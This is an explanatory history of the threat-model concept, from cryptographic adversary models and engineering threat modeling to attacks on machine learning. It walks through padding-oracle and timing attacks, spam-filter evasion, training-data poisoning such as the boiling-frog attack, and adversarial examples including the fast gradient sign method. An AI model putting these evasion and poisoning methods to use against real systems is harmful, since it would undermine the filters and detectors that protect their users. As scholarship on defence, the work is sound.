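# How machine learning security borrowed and changed the idea of a threat model

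## What a threat model meant in cryptography and software security

A threat model describes the attackers a system must withstand, usually by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. The phrase comes from computer security, where cryptographers and software engineers used it differently. Cryptographers wanted exact assumptions about an attacker so that they could prove or test a security claim under those assumptions. This narrower kind of threat model is called an adversary model. Software engineers wanted a way to list what could go wrong with a particular product and decide what to do about it, a practice called threat modeling. Machine learning researchers adopted this vocabulary in the 2000s, AI safety researchers adopted it later, and both groups changed it.

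The claim that a four-digit PIN is secure can't be judged true or false without stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose a thief wants to withdraw money from a stranger's account at a cash machine. The thief has the stranger's card but doesn't know the PIN, and gets three guesses before the machine keeps the card. If every PIN is equally likely, the thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. With unlimited guesses, the thief will eventually find the PIN, and with a small camera above the keypad, the thief needs only one try. A thief who only wants to put the machine out of service can jam the card slot without knowing the PIN.

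The bank probably also runs a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label each withdrawal as normal or suspicious. Developers mostly build classifiers by machine learning. They let a training procedure adjust a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model does well on labelled examples, instead of writing the rule themselves. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose right label is y. Its gradient with respect to θ or x lists how fast the loss changes as each number in θ or x varies. Developers use the gradient with respect to θ to find small changes to the parameters that would lower the loss, while an attacker can use the gradient with respect to x to find small changes to the input that would raise it.

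A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, and safety training is the part of that training meant to make the model refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets the model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For both classifiers and language models, a white-box attacker knows the model's internals and so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

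### The enemy who knows the system

The oldest convention about attackers concerns what they know. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military telegraph cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy and, in the English wording of *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Another is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. An army has to share its cipher with everyone who uses it and can't replace it overnight when a unit loses its equipment, but it can change a key. Cryptographers call the resulting rule Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on keeping the key secret.

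Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made this an explicit mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of each key. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key the sender picked. Shannon said he assumed this to make the problem tractable. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know what system they face, and replied that the assumption is weaker than it looks. If a codebreaker can't tell whether a message was encrypted with a substitution, a transposition or some other cipher, the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since users have to expect the enemy to discover their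 system eventually.

So the convenient assumption was also the cautious one. That was a piece of luck, and a good deal of the later argument about attackers in machine learning concerns assumptions that are convenient without being obviously cautious. (Kerckhoffs's principle itself carried over well: an adaptive attack, in machine learning, is one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.)

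Shannon was equally explicit about what the enemy can do. One part of the theory assumes that the enemy has unlimited time. Perfect secrecy then means that intercepting a cryptogram E leaves the enemy's probabilities for the message M unchanged, P(M | E) = P(M), and Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. By Shannon's estimate, the same enemy can solve a simple substitution cipher after intercepting about 30 letters of English, because by then only one sensible message fits. Another part of the theory considers how much work the solution takes. A cipher that an enemy with unlimited time could break may still be good enough against one who can do only a limited amount of work.

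### An attacker who controls the network

Shannon's enemy intercepts messages and tries to decipher them, but an attacker on a computer network can also send messages. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) specifies what such an attacker can do. Their "saboteur" can obtain any message that passes through the network. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with any other user and be contacted by them. The saboteur can't break the encryption, which Dolev and Yao assumed to be perfect. Each user X has a public encryption function E_X, which everybody can apply, and a private decryption function D_X, which only X can apply.

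These powers are enough to defeat some reasonable-looking designs. Suppose A sends B a secret M as E_B(M), with both names unencrypted, and B confirms receipt by sending back E_A(M). The saboteur Z intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with Z's and passes it on. B follows the rules and sends Z the confirmation E_Z(M), so Z can read M without breaking any encryption.

Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part, next to M, repairs the protocol. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is secure against everything their saboteur can do. They also showed that if a second layer of encryption is added to the repaired protocol, the saboteur can read M again. Z sends B's doubly encrypted confirmation to A as if it were Z's own secret, and A removes the outer layer when confirming it. Z then starts another conversation with A using what is left, and A removes the inner layer.

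This is a strong argument for exact adversary models. Informal reasoning goes wrong even on a four-line protocol, and people trust informal rules such as "more encryption is safer". Once Dolev and Yao had fixed the saboteur's powers, they could test whether a protocol was secure instead of relying on judgement. For protocols in which users only stack encryptions and decryptions, they proved that two simple conditions are necessary and sufficient for security: at least one of the two parties' encryption functions must cover the message, and nobody may apply their own decryption function in a reply without also applying their own encryption function. For protocols that also attach names, they gave an efficient algorithm for checking security. They knew that some attacks require the saboteur to wait for a conversation that A may never start, but they counted these attacks because they were considering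 the worst case.

### The chosen-ciphertext game

Dolev and Yao assumed perfect encryption. Meanwhile, other cryptographers were working out what an encryption scheme must achieve to justify that assumption, and they settled on defining security as a game. Shoup's 2004 lecture *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* describes the game roughly as follows.

1. A key generator produces a public key and a private key, and the attacker receives the public one.
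2. The attacker sends ciphertexts of any kind to a decryption oracle, an imaginary service that holds the private key, and gets the decryptions back.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result, C*.
4. The attacker may go on asking for decryptions, choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. The only forbidden question is C* itself.
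5. The attacker says which of the two messages C* contains.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the measure of success is the attacker's advantage, |Pr[correct] − ½|. A scheme is secure in this sense if every attacker with feasible computing time has a negligible advantage.

Cryptographers arrived at the full game in stages. Without any decryption oracle, it defines semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced in the early 1980s. Naor and Yung added the oracle in 1990 but closed it once the attacker had seen C*. Work from 1991, by Rackoff and Simon and by Dolev, Dwork and Naor, kept it open to the end, and cryptographers call that last version "adaptive" because the questions may depend on the answers. (Machine learning researchers use the word in the different sense given above.)

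The attacker chooses two messages and needs only one bit of information to win, namely which of them was encrypted. Suppose the cash machine encrypts PINs under the bank's public key without adding any randomness. The attacker submits 0000 and 1234, encrypts both with the public key and sees which result matches C*. The scheme is therefore insecure under this definition, even though the attacker never called the decryption oracle. This is the right result, because the same method would recover any real PIN intercepted on the line after at most 10,000 encryptions.

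Cramer and Shoup (1998) gave what appears to be the first practical scheme with a proof for the full game under a standard assumption. The assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that given a generator g of a suitable group and the powers gᵃ and gᵇ, no efficient program can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. The proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any attacker who wins the game into a program that makes this distinction. So if the assumption holds, no efficient attacker wins, even with a method nobody has thought of yet. But Shoup pointed out in *Using Hash Functions as a Hedge against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* that the scheme in its most basic form is insecure if the assumption is false. The proof also covers only attacks that use the moves the game allows.

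Cryptographers can vary the goal and the attack in a security definition separately. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1999), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, took two goals: privacy, and non-malleability, which roughly means that nobody can turn one ciphertext into another with related content. They combined each goal with three kinds of attack, one using chosen plaintexts and two using chosen ciphertexts. For each pair of definitions, they proved either that meeting one implies meeting the other, or that some scheme (under an assumption) meets one and fails the other. These proofs let cryptographers compare attackers precisely, but they don't determine which attacker a definition should assume. Phillip Rogaway, one of the four researchers, later argued in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) that people invent definitions rather than discover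 them.

### Bleichenbacher and Kocher

In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* used error messages to carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack. The paper noted that people often considered this kind of attack "only a theoretical weakness" because it presupposes a decryption service, and the obvious objection is that nobody runs one for their enemies.

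Bleichenbacher's attack targeted RSA encryption, in which a message m becomes c = mᵉ mod n. The PKCS #1 standard required senders to pad the message so that it began with the bytes 00 and 02. In SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections, a server returned an alert if a decrypted message lacked this format. An attacker who has intercepted c can pick a number s and send the server c·sᵉ mod n, which decrypts to m·s mod n. If no alert comes back, the attacker knows that m·s mod n starts with 00 and 02 and so lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the key length in bytes. This confines m to certain intervals, which the attacker narrows by trying more values of s until only one possible value of m remains.

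Bleichenbacher's formula gives roughly a million queries for a 1,024-bit key. The attacker uses nearly all of them to find the first few acceptable values of s. After that, the attacker can choose s so that each success halves the remaining range and takes only about a dozen queries. In Bleichenbacher's experiments, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The programmer Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for him. One checked only the format, another checked more but returned different alerts for different failures, and only the third revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

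Bleichenbacher's attack needed only one bit of information per query, less than the whole decryptions available to the attacker in the formal definition, whom practitioners had thought too strong. Anyone who had insisted on that definition would have rejected the padding. Two years later, *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* still described active attackers as generally theoretical, with Bleichenbacher's attack as a case where the assumption held in real life. Manger then found that implementations of the replacement standard were likely to leak information through a similar channel. An attacker would then need only a little over log₂ n queries, or slightly more than a thousand for a 1,024-bit key.

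Timing attacks were a different sort of failure. In December 1995 Paul Kocher reported in *Announce*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that one could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power, and a common method works through the bits of the exponent, performing an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. How long that multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved. An attacker who already has the first few bits can work out, for many ciphertexts, how long the next multiplication would take if it happened, and check whether the measured times rise and fall to match. If they do, the bit is 1. The attacker then moves on to the next bit. Kocher's full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, reports that the attack takes little computation and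 often requires only known ciphertexts.

This attacker is modest by the game's standards, since they need no decryptions. But the game's oracle returns only a plaintext, not how long the decryption took. A proof about the game can therefore be correct while a product that implements the scheme leaks its key to someone who measures its timing. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) named the wider class side-channel attacks, meaning attacks that use data from the implementation, and demonstrated three of them on three ciphers.

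Bleichenbacher's attack is evidence for defining security against a worst-case attacker, even an implausible one. But Kocher's attack is evidence that such a definition, however pessimistic, doesn't help against a power it leaves out.

### Rogaway's complaint

In 2015 Rogaway published *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, an essay prompted by Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Among other things, it criticizes how cryptographers picture the adversary. In talks they show it as a little red devil with horns and a pitchfork, facing a cartoon Alice and Bob. Rogaway thought this picture did damage, because people who imagine a devil will choose different problems than they would if they imagined a surveillance apparatus with a budget of $53 billion a year. He wrote that "Whimsical adversaries engender a chimerical field". He asked colleagues to imagine instead an intelligence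 agency, a multinational or a drug cartel, with lawyers, control over infrastructure and a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and to consider what would frustrate it.

Rogaway's more technical example was differential privacy, a definition under which the answers to questions about a database hardly depend on whether any one person's record is in it. The usual set-up treats the people who query the database as the adversary and its owner as trusted. Rogaway argued that past breaches suggest the main danger comes from the owner and from whoever steals or commandeers the owner's copy. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the subject, replied that the roles are abstract, so an organisation can treat its own analysts as the adversary, and that in some versions everyone keeps their own data. Rogaway granted this but kept his objection, because he expected efficiency and the wish to hold data to lead to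 centralised designs nearly every time.

Mironov is right about the mathematics, but he doesn't answer Rogaway's complaint, which is about who gets treated as the adversary by default. Rogaway isn't objecting to exactness. He spent his career writing definitions, and in the same essay he recommends more proofs for privacy tools and advises regarding all models as "suspect and dialectical".

### Threat modeling as an engineering practice

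Engineers instead started from existing systems. In the late 1960s, people with different clearances were using the same US Defense Department computers at the same time. A task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in 1970 on where such a system could leak information, covering the hardware, software, communication lines, operators, maintenance staff and users. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force concentrated on the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and writes programs to get at other people's data. He proposed a reference monitor, a small mechanism that checks every access, that no user can tamper with and that engineers can examine completely.

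Attack trees organize this kind of analysis. The root is an attacker's goal, and the branches are ways to reach it. For the cash machine, the root might be "take money from a stranger's account", with "use the stranger's card" and "bribe a bank employee" as alternatives. Using the card requires both the card and the PIN (an AND node), but any one of several ways to get the PIN will do (an OR node). The analyst then marks which leaves are feasible. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods, credit the technique to Bruce Schneier in 1999, though Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* points to a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. A tree contains only the attacks its maker thinks of. Shevchenko and colleagues note that the method gives no guidance on finding attacks and assumes that analysts are already experts.

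STRIDE was an attempt to find threats without relying on experts. It is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described it in an internal Microsoft journal in April 1999. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modeling at Microsoft, calls their paper the first to structure the process of finding threats. Shostack and Schneier had published a smart-card analysis the same year, and Shostack says their method was to be experts and think hard.

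*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, shows how engineers apply STRIDE. They draw the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and add trust boundaries to separate what they trust from what they don't. They then check each element for the threats that apply to its type: all six for processes; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows and data stores; and spoofing and repudiation for outside parties.

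Their worked example is a company that collects sales figures from its staff. The first diagram shows a database but nobody who reads it. The readers matter for security, so they go on the diagram even though a designer might call them out of scope. The questions then reveal threats no customer would think to mention, such as a salesperson overwriting an old record to hide a suspicious sale.

Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that a STRIDE analysis does not prove a system secure, because two components that each resist spoofing can still be open to it once they are connected. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a study of STRIDE in use that found a moderately low rate of false alarms but a moderately high rate of missed threats, which are the more serious error for a security method.

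By this point the attacker has a much smaller role in threat modeling, for a practical reason. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack observed that a company selling packaged software can hardly estimate its attackers' resources or motives, because the same product goes to customers with different enemies. He also found that telling engineers to "think like an attacker" was useless to many of them, and compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. The process he inherited in 2006 had roughly 17 steps, beginning with an instruction to list all assumptions, which he calls impossible in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*. His replacement comes down to four questions, none of which mentions an attacker: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? Google, Amazon and the US government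 have since adopted these questions.

### Both methods at the cash machine

Suppose the cash machine encrypts each PIN and sends it over a line to the bank. A cryptographer would describe an attacker who knows the encryption scheme and the public key, can read and replace anything on the line, and can get the bank to decrypt other ciphertexts. The attacker wins by telling which of two chosen PINs a ciphertext contains. If the scheme is proven secure against this attacker, the proof implies that a thief with the card, three guesses and a recording of the line succeeds with probability at most 3/10,000 plus a negligible amount, provided that an assumption such as decisional Diffie–Hellman is true.

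An engineer with STRIDE produces something like this:

| Threat | Property at stake | At the cash machine | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief with a stolen card replays the owner's encrypted PIN | Put a fresh number in every message |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the line turns a payout of 20 into 200 | Authenticate the whole message |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies a withdrawal | Keep logs that staff can't alter |
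| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone reads PINs off the line, or films the keypad | Encrypt the PIN, shield the keypad |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone blocks the card slot | Send a technician, accept the rest |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A technician takes over the payout software | Require two people for maintenance |

The cryptographer's sentence covers every feasible way of reading PINs off the line, including ways nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover the camera or the replay in the top row of the engineer's table. In the replay, the thief can resend the PIN without reading it, and only reading it counts as a win in the cryptographer's game. The engineer's table includes both attacks, but it has no numbers, and nobody can show that it is complete. The cryptographer's whole contribution appears in the table as "encrypt the PIN".

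Shostack noticed that people use "threat model" to mean two things. In "What's your threat model?" it means the attackers the system has to withstand, and in "can I see your threat model analysis?" it means the table.

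## The first attacker models for learning systems: spam and intrusion detection, 2004 to 2013

Researchers who studied attacks on machine learning mostly used "threat model" to mean the attackers, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) did in *The security of machine learning*. These researchers had real attackers to study, because much of the early work concerned spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in).

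Spam was especially convenient for modeling attackers. Early filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When the filters caught up, the spammers moved on to new tricks. Spammers were known to want mostly to sell things, which limited how heavily they could disguise a message, because readers still had to understand the offer. Similarly, an intruder who evades a detector gains nothing unless the attack code still works. Designers of spam filters could also learn a good deal about their attackers by reading spam, whereas Shostack's packaged-software company could hardly estimate its attackers' resources.

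### A price for every change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game with costs on both sides. The classifier gains from correct decisions, loses from mistakes, and may incur a cost to measure a feature of the input. The adversary gains when a malicious input is classified as innocent, but incurs a cost W(x, x′) for changing input x into x′. The adversary therefore looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the input past the classifier, and makes that change only if the gain exceeds the cost.

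Suppose a filter gives each word a weight and blocks any message whose weights add up to more than 2. A spammer's message contains "watches" (weight 3), "cheap" (1.5) and "buy" (1.5), for a total of 6. The spammer can lower the total by adding three words that are common in ordinary mail and have negative weights: "meeting" (−2), "syllabus" (−1.5) and "regards" (−1). Each added word dilutes the sales pitch, which lowers the message's value to the spammer by 1. The total has to fall by at least 4, and the best two words lower it by only 3.5, so the spammer needs all three. They bring the total down to 1.5 and reduce the message's value by 3. Adding them is worthwhile if a delivered message would otherwise be worth 20, but not if it would be worth 2.

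Dalvi and colleagues attacked naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. Roughly, the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above a threshold. A word's weight is the logarithm of how much more likely it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The test set came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. In the attack, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each spam message delivered. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer could add words.

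They then built a filter that accounts for this spammer's disguises. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that message. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. In another version of the game, where the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

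This recovery depends on exact assumptions about the opponent. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's weights but expects the old filter. The researchers chose the values 1 and 20 rather than measuring what spammers pay or earn. Taken literally, the new filter gives zero probability to any spam that the old filter would have blocked and that the spammer could have disguised at a profit, because a rational spammer would never send it as it is. A lazy spammer who sends the watch advertisement unchanged therefore gets through. Dalvi and colleagues mention a benefit of this, that the filter stops blocking legitimate mail that merely resembles undisguised spam. But a filter tuned to one particular spammer isn't guaranteed to stop a less capable one, whereas a protocol that withstands Dolev and Yao's saboteur also withstands anyone with fewer powers.

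### An attacker who has to find out

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker can send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks, so the filter serves as an oracle, much as Bleichenbacher's server did. The attacker starts from an ideal message xᵃ, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and the cost of sending x instead is

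a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The attacker's task is to find the cheapest message that the filter lets through, or one nearly as cheap, without too many queries.

The spammer's best disguise depends on the cost assigned to each change as well as the number of changes. The watch seller could get past the example filter with only two changes, deleting "watches" and adding "meeting", but the message would no longer say what is for sale. If deleting the product's name has a cost of 10, adding the three harmless words still has the lowest total cost.

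Lowd and Meek proved results for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold as the example filter does. If the features are continuous numbers, an attacker can come as close as they like to the smallest alteration that evades the filter, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is harder when the features are words that are either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They start from a legitimate message that passes the filter and treat it as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam. Then they undo changes, or replace two changes with one, until no such step produces a message that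 passes.

For the experiment, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The attacker never found a first word that made a difference in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In the remaining runs, the disguise needed at most 50% more changes than the minimum, and over half the time it needed at most 17% more. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words typically changed 23 words and made 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker typically changed 34 words and made 25,000 queries.

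That is still a lot of test messages. But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that a real spammer doesn't need a message close to the best possible one and can stop at any that is good enough. It also noted that attacks can be harder in practice, because the attacker has to write an actual email that produces the desired features, which may be difficult or impossible.

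A spam message disguised in this way is an adversarial example, an input an attacker designs to make a model err. Yet *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) dates the discovery of such attacks to a 2014 paper on image classifiers.

### Attacks on training, and the three axes

The spammers described so far change only their own messages. But many filters and detectors retrain regularly on recent data, some of which comes from attackers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) therefore sorted attacks along three axes, with an intrusion detector as the running example.

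- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data and so changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any error of a broad kind. There is a continuous range between them.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors, including the rejection of harmless inputs, that the system becomes unusable.

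Huang and colleagues added privacy to the third axis to cover attackers who use a system's answers to learn confidential facts about the people in its training data.

Four attacks from this literature show how the axes work:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Influence | Specificity | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good words | Adds innocent words to a particular spam message | Exploratory | Targeted | Integrity |
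| Dictionary | Sends mail containing a whole dictionary, so that the retrained filter distrusts ordinary words | Causative | Indiscriminate | Availability |
| Focused | Sends mail containing words expected in one legitimate message | Causative | Targeted | Availability |
| Boiling frog | Adds more junk traffic each week, so that a network monitor comes to accept it | Causative | Targeted | Integrity |

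The dictionary attack, which blocks other people's mail, can help a spammer because a user whose filter keeps hiding real messages is likely to switch it off and see the spam again. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless. A business owner could use the focused attack to make a competitor miss an order.

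In the boiling-frog attack, the attacker adds junk traffic to a chosen route before launching a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target. The monitor learns from the junk to treat large swings on that route as normal. When the attacker added all the junk in a single week, a 10% average increase in traffic raised the share of later floods that the monitor missed from under 4% to 28%. Spreading the junk over many weeks makes it harder to notice.

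The axes classify attacks but don't measure the attacker's strength, which Huang and colleagues judged from the details of each application. They dismissed attacks on SpamBayes that would require users to label spam as legitimate, because users are hard to fool into that mistake. In the network case, they assumed the attacker could add traffic but not delay or discard anyone else's. They also distinguished an attacker who can insert a few data points of any kind from one who can alter every data point, but only to a limited degree.

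They cited Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They were more hesitant to assume that the attacker also knows all the features and training data, which they thought might be too pessimistic. Shannon could simply call his pessimistic assumption safe, but pessimism has a drawback in machine learning. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that changes making a learner more robust in the worst case generally make it less effective on average.

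Researchers could sometimes calculate the attacker's effort exactly. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues considered a simple detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data. The attacker knows everything about the detector, supplies all the new data, and tries to move the average far enough that the detector accepts a particular intrusion. If the detector started with N data points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) points from the attacker. With 1,000 initial points and a distance of two radii, that is about 6,400 points. The result resembles those in cryptography because it sets a lower bound on the work required of even a fully informed attacker, but it applies only to a detector too crude for serious use. The bound also depends on the detector never discarding old data, which makes it slow to adapt when normal behaviour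 changes.

### A maximum distance

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) put the existing elements of an attacker model into a form that applied to many kinds of classifier. It specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

In this threat model, the attacker tries to make the classifier's score, g(x), as low as possible. The score is positive for inputs the classifier labels malicious and negative for those it labels legitimate. If the attacker stopped as soon as the score fell below zero, the defender could defeat the attack by moving the threshold slightly.

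"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) describes attackers with two levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, may label it by querying the real classifier, trains a substitute on it, and attacks the substitute.

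As for capability, the attacker can't touch the training data and must keep the altered input within a maximum distance of the original x⁰:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

To solve this, the attacker computes the gradient of g with respect to the input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step leads too far from x⁰, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats this until the score stops falling.

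Biggio and colleagues tried the method on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF is likely to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions and measured distance as the number of added keywords. They set the detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, then raised the maximum distance, d_max, from 0 to 50 to show a designer how quickly each classifier got worse as the attacker was allowed more additions. Linear classifiers failed almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers with limited knowledge did only slightly worse, even with a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files.

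Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat in places, which left the gradient with no useful direction. Adding a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones made the attack work far better, which showed that much of the apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the search.

The choice of d depended on the application, but d was meant to reflect "the adversary's effort required to manipulate samples or the cost of these manipulations". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives two examples. Adding material to a malicious PDF makes the file larger and slower to transmit, so it infects fewer machines. Altering many words in a spam message makes it less likely to convey its point.

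A distance of 10 thus meant that the attacker had given up ten units of something they valued. It did not measure whether anybody could notice the change, and few people ever look at the structural keywords of a PDF. Norms, the standard mathematical measures of size, could also measure the attacker's sacrifice. Huang and colleagues had already described extending the search for evasions that required little sacrifice to cases where the sacrifice was measured by an ℓp norm, such as ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

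The maximum distance simplified the earlier idea of cost. Dalvi's spammer weighs each change against the value of a sale, whereas a fixed limit makes every change within it free and every change beyond it impossible. With a limit of two added words, the watch seller fails however much a sale is worth. A fixed limit is easier to compute with, and it is reasonable as long as someone can explain why the attacker would stop there. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticised later work for unrealistic limits but exempted research on spam detection that had justified its limit on the number of changes.

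The 2013 paper also contains an example without such a justification. Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier took it for a 7, limiting the total change in the grey levels of its pixels. They called this a toy example and described no attacker who would find it difficult to change a grey level. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, describes the same kind of distance constraint in attacks on image classifiers. By then, researchers mostly treated the constraint as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

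## How small perturbations became the standard attacker, 2013 to 2020

The idea of limiting an attacker to changes that people would hardly notice came from research on image classifiers. That research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which studied deep neural networks, classifiers built from many layers of simple units. The researchers could make a network mislabel every image they tried by changing it very slightly. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", but they did not mention an attacker or what one might want from the classifier.

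The result was puzzling because these networks did well on images they had never seen. A network that recognises new photographs of buses ought to recognise the same photograph with a little noise on it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this expectation by looking for the nearest counterexample. For an image x, with its m pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

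minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of r. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight to find a small change that worked. On AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, they turned randomly chosen pictures into "ostriches". The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in which a digital image usually stores brightness.

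Random noise does far less damage than deliberately chosen changes. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The altered images also fooled other networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, but 43% of the time when they enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused 2.7% errors, so the weakness was not just an accident of one training run. They described the networks as having "blind spots" and suggested adding such images to the training data to make networks more accurate.

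### The precision of a pixel

Two of the same researchers soon offered an explanation and a much faster attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper starts from the fact that digital images often use 8 bits for each value, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier therefore shouldn't change its answer when every value changes by less than that. This condition limits the largest change to any single value, known as the max norm.

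The argument is about what a classifier ought to ignore. It gives no reason why someone attacking the classifier would keep to the limit.

Goodfellow and colleagues then explained how tiny changes to many inputs can add up. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, they can raise the sum most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. The sum then rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With weights of size 0.5 and ε = 1/255, the sum rises by about 6 for 3,072 inputs but only 0.02 for 12. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and would typically move the sum for 3,072 inputs by only about 0.1, which is why random noise is a poor attack.

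Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph, using ε = 0.007, where ε is the most that any pixel value could change. This was the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the values. The paper used ε = 0.25 for the handwritten digits in MNIST, and a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits.

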